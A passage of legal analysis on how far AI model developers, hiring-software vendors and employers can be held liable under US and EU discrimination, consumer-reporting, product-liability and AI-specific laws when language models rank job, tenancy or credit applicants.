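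Regulations that took effect in California on 1 October 2025 make the agency theory easier to plead. They define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", to exercise a function such as screening applicants, including through an automated system. An applicant's lawyer would use the word "indirectly" to argue that the definition covers the developer as well as the vendor. The regulations also make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence.

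The best argument for holding the developer liable comes from Judge Lin's spreadsheet comparison. If software becomes an agent by contributing judgement instead of applying the employer's criteria, most of the judgement in the ranker comes from the model the developer trained. The vendor added only a paragraph of instructions and a sort function. The model determines, for example, whether six years in a warehouse counts as logistics experience.

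The argument against treating the model developer as an agent is that agents act on someone's behalf. The employer chose the vendor and knowingly gave it part of the screening, but may not know which model the vendor uses. The developer sells the same service to translators and programmers. A developer that only answers requests from the vendor's program looks more like an agent's supplier than an agent. That seems the better view when the vendor has ordinary access to a model, and even more so when the vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It is much less convincing if the developer sells its own hiring product or helps the vendor adapt the model to an employer's past hiring decisions.

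### The federal retreat from disparate impact

*Mobley* rests mainly on disparate impact, which the federal government has stopped enforcing. After the executive order of April 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced that from 30 September 2025 it would stop investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. National Law Review found that the EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms is no longer on its website.

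In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the existing three-step test and argues for a much narrower one.

Suppose a woman challenges the ranker's deduction for career gaps. Under the existing test, she must first show that the deduction itself causes a disparate impact on women. The employer must then show that the deduction is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, such as scoring recent experience without penalizing the gap.

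The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that selection procedures are job related and require the employer to show only that they are rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It would also require plaintiffs to provide stronger proof of causation from the start of the case and specific evidence about any alternative procedure they propose. Under this reading, the law prohibits only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That would exclude most claims about language models, because few of them involve an intent to discriminate.

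The opinion's main argument is that employers who fear liability will start making decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The concern is reasonable and applies to software too, because a vendor could fix a poor selection ratio by adding points for members of one group. But a vendor can also fix it by no longer deducting points for something that doesn't predict performance, which treats nobody differently because of race or sex.

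The opinion doesn't change the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it, according to Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the opinion binds only the EEOC, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement.

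The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The US housing department has proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations, but it can't undo the court's interpretation of the statute. Disparate-impact claims are more vulnerable in credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly mention them and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows them. Lenders have long looked to a federal regulation and its commentary for the rule, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from that regulation. That change would weaken private claims more than a change to the EEOC's guidelines would.

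States have supported disparate impact claims while federal enforcement has narrowed. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 declaring the doctrine valid and enforceable under state and federal law. DCI Consulting counts four states that recently wrote it into statute or otherwise strengthened it. JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* reports that the state's rules cover hiring, housing and lending, and explain how disparate impact analysis applies to automated tools. An applicant's chances now depend more on where she lives and whether she can find a lawyer, because the federal agency that used to investigate these claims won't pursue one based on disparate impact alone.

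### The score as a consumer report

Discrimination law doesn't help an applicant whom the ranker rejected because it misread a date, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 might. The Act regulates companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers, for a fee, to supply reports to others. A consumer report includes a communication about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that helps decide whether she gets credit, insurance or a job. Before rejecting someone because of such a report, an employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights.

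In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, arguing that its applicant scores are consumer reports. According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), Eightfold scores and ranks candidates with its own large language model, so it is both vendor and developer. The plaintiffs allege that it compiles data from sources such as social media profiles and sells rankings to large employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that it also allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications.

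Eightfold denies gathering data from social media. The case moved from state to federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for employers' internal use. The theory remains an allegation, and the latest reported step, in July 2026, is Eightfold's reply brief, which MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) describes.

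The Eightfold case worries vendors because the plaintiffs don't have to prove bias. They need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, and the Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to National Law Review. If the ranker's scores were consumer reports and its vendor wilfully ignored the Act, one vacancy with 1,000 applicants could cost the vendor between $100,000 and $1 million.

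TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the suit stretches developers' responsibility and asks judges to settle a matter for legislators. The statute's age is a weak objection, since "evaluating" information describes a model's scoring well enough. A better objection is that an employer's own staff could evaluate the same résumé without creating a consumer report, and it is unclear why renting software should change that. The plaintiffs answer that if Eightfold adds outside data the applicant never supplied, she can't correct it unless someone shows her the file.

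The ranker uses only the applicant's résumé and the job description, so its vendor has a stronger defence than Eightfold would have if the allegations about outside data were true. The developer's defence is stronger still because, although it literally evaluates the résumé's text, it returns the score to the vendor's program and its purpose is not to supply reports on applicants. A developer whose model searched the web for each applicant and wrote a profile would face a much greater risk of liability.

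Where the Act does apply, it covers technical mistakes. A coding error at a credit reporting agency changed some of the scores it sent to lenders between 17 March and 8 April 2022. Consumers alleged that the agency had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure maximum possible accuracy. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a federal court in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement in August 2026. A company that misreads payslips across thousands of rental applications would face a similar claim if a court treated its output as a consumer report.

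### Tenant-screening companies and landlords

Two federal courts in New England have disagreed about whether a screening company can violate the Fair Housing Act when a landlord makes the final decision.

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Black and Hispanic renters in Massachusetts who used housing vouchers challenged SafeRent's score, which relied on credit history and gave no weight to the vouchers, even though they pay much of the rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 the court ruled that the main discrimination claims were plausible and could proceed, because the Fair Housing Act's ban on making housing unavailable for discriminatory reasons isn't limited to landlords. The case settled before the court decided whether the score discriminated. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $2.275 million, including lawyers' fees, and to restrict its use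 of scores for voucher holders for five years. The court approved the settlement in November 2024.

The CoreLogic case did go to trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her flat in Connecticut, and the landlord refused after CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. In 2023 the trial court found that CoreLogic was not liable for housing discrimination, because the landlord chose the criteria and made the decision. But it found that the company had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act in handling Arroyo's request for the file. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, so the trial court's housing ruling may no longer stand.

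The two results can be reconciled because SafeRent designed the scoring method and kept the weights to itself, while CoreLogic's software filtered records according to settings the landlord chose. Judge Lin drew a similar distinction between software that contributes judgement and a spreadsheet. A vendor whose model turns a tenant's records into a score resembles SafeRent. In claims against the developer, the housing cases offer applicants one advantage over *Mobley*, since the Act's wording focuses on conduct and an applicant might not have to prove a chain of agency. She would still have to show that the developer, and not just its customers, made the flat unavailable to her.

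### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, which under the federal regulation include anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

This duty is hard to meet with a general-purpose model. Its stated reasons may omit what influenced its recommendation, as in the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, or may be as vague as "other", which models listed as a reason in the mortgage audit. A lender is safer if it uses the model to extract facts and then decides by applying criteria the lender can state.

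Massachusetts enforced these duties against Earnest, a student lender, in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the lender had not tested its models for disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and sent inaccurate reasons for refusals. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test and oversee its models. No court ruled on the allegations, but the settlement shows that a state can pursue disparate impact claims in lending while federal agencies abandon them.

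The Act is unlikely to cover a developer that supplies a model to a lender's vendor, because the developer doesn't extend credit, set terms or regularly take part in decisions about borrowers in any ordinary sense. A vendor whose recommendation the lender nearly always follows is closer to meeting the definition.

### Helping someone else discriminate

An applicant might argue instead that the developer helped the employer break the law. California prohibits anyone, employer or not, from aiding or abetting employment discrimination. Mobley made this claim against Workday, and in 2024 the court dismissed it but allowed him to amend it. According to Cooley, he had not alleged that any specific employer discriminated against him or that Workday knew about it.

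The Supreme Court took a similarly strict approach to knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the Islamic State by hosting and recommending its content. The court unanimously rejected the claim because liability required conscious and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing, and it wasn't enough to provide the same service to everyone while knowing in general that terrorists used it. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism statute, so it doesn't control state discrimination law, but a developer would cite it.

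The comparison favours a developer that knows only that some customers probably misuse its model, but is less helpful once the developer knows about a particular customer. Suppose the developer's investigator reads standing instructions telling a vendor's ranker to mark down applicants over 50, and the developer does nothing for six months because the vendor is a large account. The developer then knows what the vendor is doing and keeps supplying the model used to do it. Skipping human review is different because it breaks the developer's policy but isn't in itself discrimination.

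### Negligence and defective products

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm that results. An applicant could argue that a developer should have tested its model more carefully before letting vendors use it in hiring, but she would struggle to show that the developer owed her a duty of care. In litigation over Equifax's credit scores, apparently the case that led to the $100 million settlement, the judge dismissed the negligence claim because the plaintiffs could not identify a duty that the company owed them, according to Duane Morris. Equifax held files on those consumers and sold scores about them, so a developer that knows nothing about the applicant has a stronger argument that it owes her no duty.

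Negligence and product liability claims are also difficult because they mainly compensate for injury to people and damage to property. A rejected applicant has usually lost pay or a cheaper loan, and courts generally refuse to compensate purely economic losses under these theories when the applicant and the defendant are strangers. Losing housing can lead to illness or injury, but the applicant would have to prove that the refusal caused it.

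Product liability also has a special rule for component suppliers. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, a supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm, or if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes that product defective. A steelmaker isn't normally responsible for a badly designed ladder made from its steel. By the same logic, a developer isn't responsible for a vendor's decision to deduct points for career gaps, but might be responsible for a model that scores identical résumés differently by race.

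A Florida court applied this rule to a language model in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. The court let her pursue Google as a component supplier because she alleged that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the chatbot. The parties later settled. This is the closest a US court has come to holding that a model's supplier could be liable for another company's product, but the harm was a death, so the ruling does not remove the obstacle of economic loss. Scholars have proposed treating AI systems more broadly as products or imposing new duties on those who build them. Courts would have to extend existing law considerably before either idea helped someone who had lost only a job.

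### The theories applied to the ranker

The table covers hypothetical cases in which the developer provides ordinary access to a general-purpose model. In the housing and credit rows, the same product scores tenants or borrowers.

| Theory | Deployer | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment discrimination | Directly liable as the employer | Plausibly liable as an agent under *Mobley*; no finding yet | Untested; must have screened applicants on the employer's behalf |
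| Consumer reporting | Must give notice and a copy if the score is a consumer report | Alleged against Eightfold; harder to show if the only source is the résumé | Weak unless it compiles or sells profiles |
| Housing discrimination | Directly liable as the landlord | *SafeRent* allowed the claim; the CoreLogic trial court rejected it | Untested; hard to show that it made housing unavailable |
| Credit discrimination and reasons | Directly liable as the lender; must explain refusals | Possible if it regularly takes part in decisions | Unlikely |
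| Aiding and abetting | Usually the main wrongdoer | Possible if it knows that an employer discriminates and helps | Possible only with similar knowledge of a particular customer |
| Negligence and product liability | Weak, because the loss is usually economic | Weak for the same reason | Weaker, because of the component-supplier rule and the lack of a duty |

A developer also has to consider the cost of being sued. Defending against a claim may take years, as Workday has found, even if the claim eventually fails, and early rulings depend on what the plaintiffs allege. If an applicant added a developer to a suit against a vendor, the applicant's lawyers could seek the developer's test results and its records of how the vendor used the model.

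### The usage policy in court

A developer's usage policy could help it in three of these disputes. In an agency case, a term that leaves every decision to a qualified person supports the argument that the developer never agreed to screen applicants for anyone. In an aiding case, a ban on discrimination is evidence that the developer didn't encourage it. In a product case, the developer could argue that a vendor who ignored the policy misused the component.

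None of these arguments is conclusive, because courts look at what a product does as well as what its seller wrote about it. Workday told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. That position didn't get the case dismissed, and Judge Lin used the company's own marketing against it. If a developer's policy requires careful review but its sales pages promise to cut recruiters' reading time by 90%, a plaintiff will probably quote both.

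The wording of a usage policy can also hurt the developer that wrote it. Workday denied that its software makes recommendations, and much of the argument over the collective depended on that word. Anthropic's policy expressly treats ranking candidates as a high-risk recommendation, and an applicant's lawyer would offer this as proof that Anthropic knew what its model contributes to hiring. OpenAI's list of high-stakes areas and Google's examples support the same point less precisely.

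A developer's usage policy can be evidence that it foresaw a harm, but how much that matters depends on the claim. Foreseeability is part of negligence, so a policy that describes the danger makes it hard for the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The applicant must still establish a duty and a loss that the law compensates. The policy adds little to a disparate-impact claim, which requires neither intent nor foresight. Aiding and abetting generally requires knowledge of a particular wrong, and a policy addressed to every customer shows only that the developer knew misuse was possible.

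A developer's enforcement records create more legal risk for it than its usage policy does. If the records show that a classifier flagged a vendor's applicant-ranking tool in March, that an investigator found an instruction to mark down older applicants in April, and that nobody contacted the vendor, the plaintiff can use the policy to explain why the developer should have acted. The records would help the developer if they showed that it questioned the vendor within a week and suspended it in May.

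This gives a cautious lawyer some reason to recommend a vague policy and little monitoring. That would be poor advice if it left the developer unable to show that it had done anything. Removing the policy also wouldn't make the harm unforeseeable, since *Mobley* and the published audits have made it widely known. A developer that tightens its rules after a complaint also has some protection, because federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect. The plaintiff may still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes it.

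## Meeting the statutes that address AI developers

Unlike the older discrimination and consumer laws, AI-specific statutes explicitly address AI developers. They still place most duties on the vendor and the deployer, and some of the most relevant duties don't yet apply. But a few of the statutes make a developer's obligations depend on what its usage policy permits.

### Which uses are high-risk in the EU

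The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets its most demanding rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and four of its entries matter here:

- recruiting and evaluating job applicants, and decisions about promotion or dismissal
- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
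- deciding, for a public authority, who can receive essential benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim them

Private renting has no entry of its own. A tool that scores tenants' ability to pay probably counts as assessing creditworthiness, but one that only checks criminal records may not.

According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The exception doesn't cover the résumé ranker, because the ranker profiles applicants by evaluating their suitability for work, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

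Human review doesn't change the classification either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant because it doesn't change the system's intended purpose.

### Who counts as the provider

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. For the ranker, that is the vendor, which must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the ranker against the Act's requirements before selling it. The employer has lighter duties, such as assigning competent reviewers and telling applicants that it uses the system.

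The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface. A developer can therefore have two roles, as the supplier of a model to the ranker's vendor and as the provider of its own chat assistant, which is a general-purpose system.

Article 25 applies when someone other than the developer changes what a system is for. Suppose an employer sets up the developer's chat assistant to score job applicants. If the assistant wasn't already high-risk, the employer has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider, with the same duties as a company that sells hiring software.

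The developer stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to help the new provider. A regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

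Article 25(4), which covers suppliers, is more relevant to the vendor. The vendor and the company that supplies its model must sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the list of supplies that require such an agreement. Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exemption for a supplier that forbids high-risk uses.

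The amendment also exposed companies that breach either duty to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million.

Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A developer that releases a model under the Apache licence may therefore need a written agreement with a vendor it has never heard of. A standard document published with the model might be enough, but the Act doesn't settle this.

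### When a policy doesn't exclude high-risk uses

The Commission's draft guidelines give developers a stronger reason to exclude high-risk uses than the duty to assist does. If a company presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk from the start, and the developer is its provider. The guidelines list usage policies among the documents that count in determining the intended purpose.

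The guidelines require a developer to describe any limit on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials. A restriction in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the company's material promotes the restricted use. For example, a developer couldn't ban résumé screening in its policy and also publish a case study about a customer that screens résumés with its assistant.

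On this reading, the general policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't exclude high-risk uses, because all three allow hiring decisions that a person reviews or supervises. If the final guidelines keep this passage, each company will have to either exclude these uses from its assistant in Europe or take on a provider's duties for that assistant.

The passage is open to challenge because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its materials, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring hasn't specified it. The Commission's reading would also mean that hardly any developer of a general-purpose system owes the help under Article 25(2) that legislators described in such detail in July. A developer that excludes high-risk uses owes no help, and one that doesn't exclude them would already be the provider of a high-risk system.

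The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and has promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

### What model developers must document

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request (Annex XI) and give a shorter set of information to companies that build on the model (Annex XII). Both must include the model's acceptable use policy. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

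Klyman notes that the Act doesn't require the developer to restrict any particular use or to enforce its policy. A European vendor is entitled to see the developer's rule on hiring, but these provisions don't require the developer to check whether anyone follows it. By contrast, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to act against illegal use, including by warning or suspending users.

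The vendor also gets less information about bias than it needs. Developers must cover methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data, where applicable, in their documentation for the AI Office, but not in their documentation for vendors. Neither annex requires a paired test on résumés. If a developer knows that its model's interview rates shift by several points when a prompt describes the employer, the vendor will probably have to get that information through the written agreement under Article 25(4).

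Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This exemption doesn't extend to the written agreement.

The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. According to Heaton (2026), *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, it took its first formal step later that month, when it asked several developers about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Those questions weren't specific to hiring or lending. Heaton thinks the more practical benefit for small businesses is the information they can now request from suppliers.

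### The ranker without an exclusion and with one

Suppose a developer's policy allows customers to rank job applicants if a person reviews the results, and a vendor builds a ranker on the model. The vendor becomes the ranker's provider. The developer must give the vendor the model documentation, including the usage policy, and agree in writing what further help it will provide. That help might include a fixed version of the model to test, notice before the version changes, and the results of the developer's own bias tests. A developer that refuses to make any such agreement risks a fine.

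On the Commission's reading, the employer that scores applicants with the developer's chat assistant is only a deployer, because hiring is already one of the assistant's intended purposes. The developer therefore has to assess and document the assistant as a high-risk system for credit and benefits as well as hiring, since its usage policy allows reviewed decisions in all three areas.

Now suppose the policy forbids customers in the EU to use the model or the assistant to evaluate job applicants, with or without review, and the developer's sales material agrees. An employer that uses the assistant for this purpose anyway becomes its provider and can't demand help from the developer. The employer very probably can't document a system it didn't build, so in practice it can't lawfully use the assistant for this purpose.

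The exclusion protects the developer less well against the vendor, because Article 25(2) refers to AI *systems*, but the vendor bought access to a *model*. If the vendor ignores the ban and builds the ranker, it could argue that Article 25(4) still entitles it to an agreement on assistance. The developer would answer that a duty to specify assistance doesn't oblige it to supply a model for a use it has refused. The developer's argument seems stronger while it doesn't know about the ranker, but is harder to defend if it finds out and keeps accepting the vendor's payments. A developer that relies on an exclusion should therefore close the account when it learns of the banned use.

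If the vendor obeys the restriction, the developer's model doesn't score the applicant, although another model may. A vendor that disobeys still uses the developer's model to score her, but has had less help finding the model's faults than it would have under the first policy.

### The postponed dates

The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules for hiring, credit and benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the duty to assist and the requirement for a written agreement also do not apply until then. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

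EU legislators gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding requirement, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, they published the first standard for high-risk systems that month. It covers quality management, and they are still working on the rest.

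A vendor that sells its ranker before December 2027 may avoid the rules for longer, because they cover existing systems only after a significant change in design. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm that a vendor can keep selling an unchanged product to new customers. But a ranker built on someone else's model may be hard to keep unchanged. If the developer retires that model and the vendor switches to one that scores applicants differently, a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, including benefits agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

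Supervision also depends on whether the same company built both the model and the system. National authorities will generally supervise the vendor's ranker. The AI Office will supervise most systems that a developer builds on its own model, so a developer that sells its own hiring product will answer to the same body that oversees its models.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so an injured person could sue both the vendor and the developer. Neither can use a contract term to exclude that liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect where the technology makes one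 too hard to prove.

The directive doesn't cover the loss of a job or loan. It entitles people to compensation for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Its recitals list pure economic loss and discrimination among the harms that don't by themselves create liability.

An applicant whose rejection led to a diagnosed depressive illness could try to claim for the illness and the resulting loss of earnings. She would have to show that a defect in the ranker caused her illness, which would be hard because unemployment usually has several causes. Most rejected applicants would have no claim, however badly the model performed.

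The AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to applicants. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI under national fault rules, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. European applicants therefore still depend on national law, EU discrimination law and data protection law, including the rule on automated decisions that the SCHUFA case expanded.

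### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the broadest US law on developers' responsibility for consequential decisions. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. This duty covered risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so a developer could have narrowed the duty by forbidding a use in its contracts. Developers also had to document their systems for deployers and tell the state attorney general about any discrimination they discovered.

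The Act exempted systems that answer questions and make recommendations in ordinary language if an acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption didn't mention enforcement, so a chatbot's developer would have needed only to have such a policy. But a system lost the exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The exemption would have covered a chatbot that explained how to apply for a loan, but not the ranker.

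Legislators moved the Act's start date from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the Act while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act before it took effect. The Act's original sponsor called it "pretty aggressive", CBS News (2026) reports.

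Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the developer x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and several procedural duties, including the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

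Developers must also give deployers documentation of a technology's intended uses, its known harmful or inappropriate uses, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A usage policy already contains some of this, but a list of forbidden uses doesn't describe how the model fails. A developer that knows its model misreads payslips from self-employed tenants would need to add that.

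The duties apply to technology that "may be used to materially influence" a consequential decision. The ranker clearly qualifies. A general-purpose model can be used that way too, so a developer should check how the statute defines a developer before assuming that a ban in its policy puts it outside the law. The ban would at least help show which uses the developer considers inappropriate.

### Illinois, Texas, California and New York City

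An Illinois amendment in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment and other employment decisions, and requires them to notify people that they use AI in these decisions. Because these duties apply to employers, the amendment affects developers mainly through customers that ask for help with compliance.

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, does cover developers. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. A developer that bans discrimination and sells the same model to everyone faces little risk under this ban. The law also protects a defendant when another person misuses its system, and gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. But the attorney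 general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, limitations and safeguards.

Besides the employment regulations on agents discussed earlier, California has a statute, AB 316, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't give applicants a new claim, but it removes one defense from developers they can already sue.

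Under the state's privacy regulations, a business that supplies decision-making technology to another business for significant decisions must pass on the facts its customer needs for a risk assessment. A business must also carry out its own assessment if it uses personal information to train technology that it intends for such decisions. Permitting others to use the technology that way counts as intending it. A developer that forbids the use can therefore argue that it needs no assessment under this rule. The argument is weaker for a developer that permits the use subject to human review.

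New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, to publish a summary of the audit, and to notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law places no duty on the model's developer, and an auditor can calculate selection rates without the developer's help.

### Federal override and bills in Congress

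The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and he singled out Colorado's.

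Developers still have to follow these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. But the order may have influenced legislators. Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to reconsider its law.

Congress has not enacted a general rule on developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove the main obstacle to a product liability claim over a lost job or loan. A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it deliberately used the product contrary to its intended use. A clear usage restriction would therefore help a developer, although the bill would also stop developers from waiving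 people's rights by contract.

The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about the model. Most recruiters and property managers probably wouldn't count as professionals under the bill.

A more recent proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is still a discussion draft and would not override stronger state laws. The phrase "unintended actions" would fit an agent that sends rejection emails nobody asked for, but it less obviously fits a model that returns a low score when asked for a score, even if the score is wrong. The current Congress ends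 in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Which laws reward a ban

The table compares a developer that forbids the use of its model to evaluate applicants with one that permits it.

| Law | What a ban gains the developer | What the developer owes if it permits the use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for its own chat assistant | Avoids a provider's duties on the Commission's draft reading, and the duty to assist | The full duties of a high-risk provider on that reading |
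| EU AI Act, for models supplied to vendors | An untested argument against the written agreement | Model documentation, plus agreed information and access |
| EU product liability | Almost nothing, because lost jobs and loans aren't covered | No added duty |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Evidence of which uses it considers inappropriate | Documentation for deployers, if the law covers it |
| Texas | Evidence that it didn't intend discrimination | Information if the attorney general demands it |
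| California privacy rules | An argument that it needs no assessment for this purpose | Facts for the customer's risk assessment, and possibly its own assessment |
| Illinois and New York City | Nothing | Nothing directly |

Only the EU's rules for AI systems give developers a strong reason to ban these uses, though California's privacy rules give them a weak one. Colorado's new law and the EU's rules for AI models mainly give developers reason to provide their customers with documentation. Illinois and New York City impose no duties on developers, and Texas imposes almost none.

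Under the two parts of the EU Act, a developer that sells both a chat assistant and access to its models has good reason to exclude hiring from the assistant but less reason to exclude it from model access. If it allowed hiring uses in the assistant, it would become the provider of a high-risk system for every customer. When a vendor builds a hiring tool on the model, the vendor is the provider, and the developer's main extra duty is to agree with the vendor what help it will give. The developer could therefore forbid employers to score applicants in the assistant but let vendors build tools that rank applicants once they have signed the Article 25(4) agreement.

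## Choosing between restriction, monitoring and approved channels

A developer that might have to pay for unlawful decisions made with its model can tighten its contract terms, block some requests, monitor its customers more closely, or limit this use of its model to an approved channel, open only to customers or products that the developer or an outside body has checked. No US court appears to have made a developer pay for another company's hiring or lending decision, so there is no record of how developers respond when one does. Any forecast must therefore rely on the cost of each response and on how developers have handled other risks, mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

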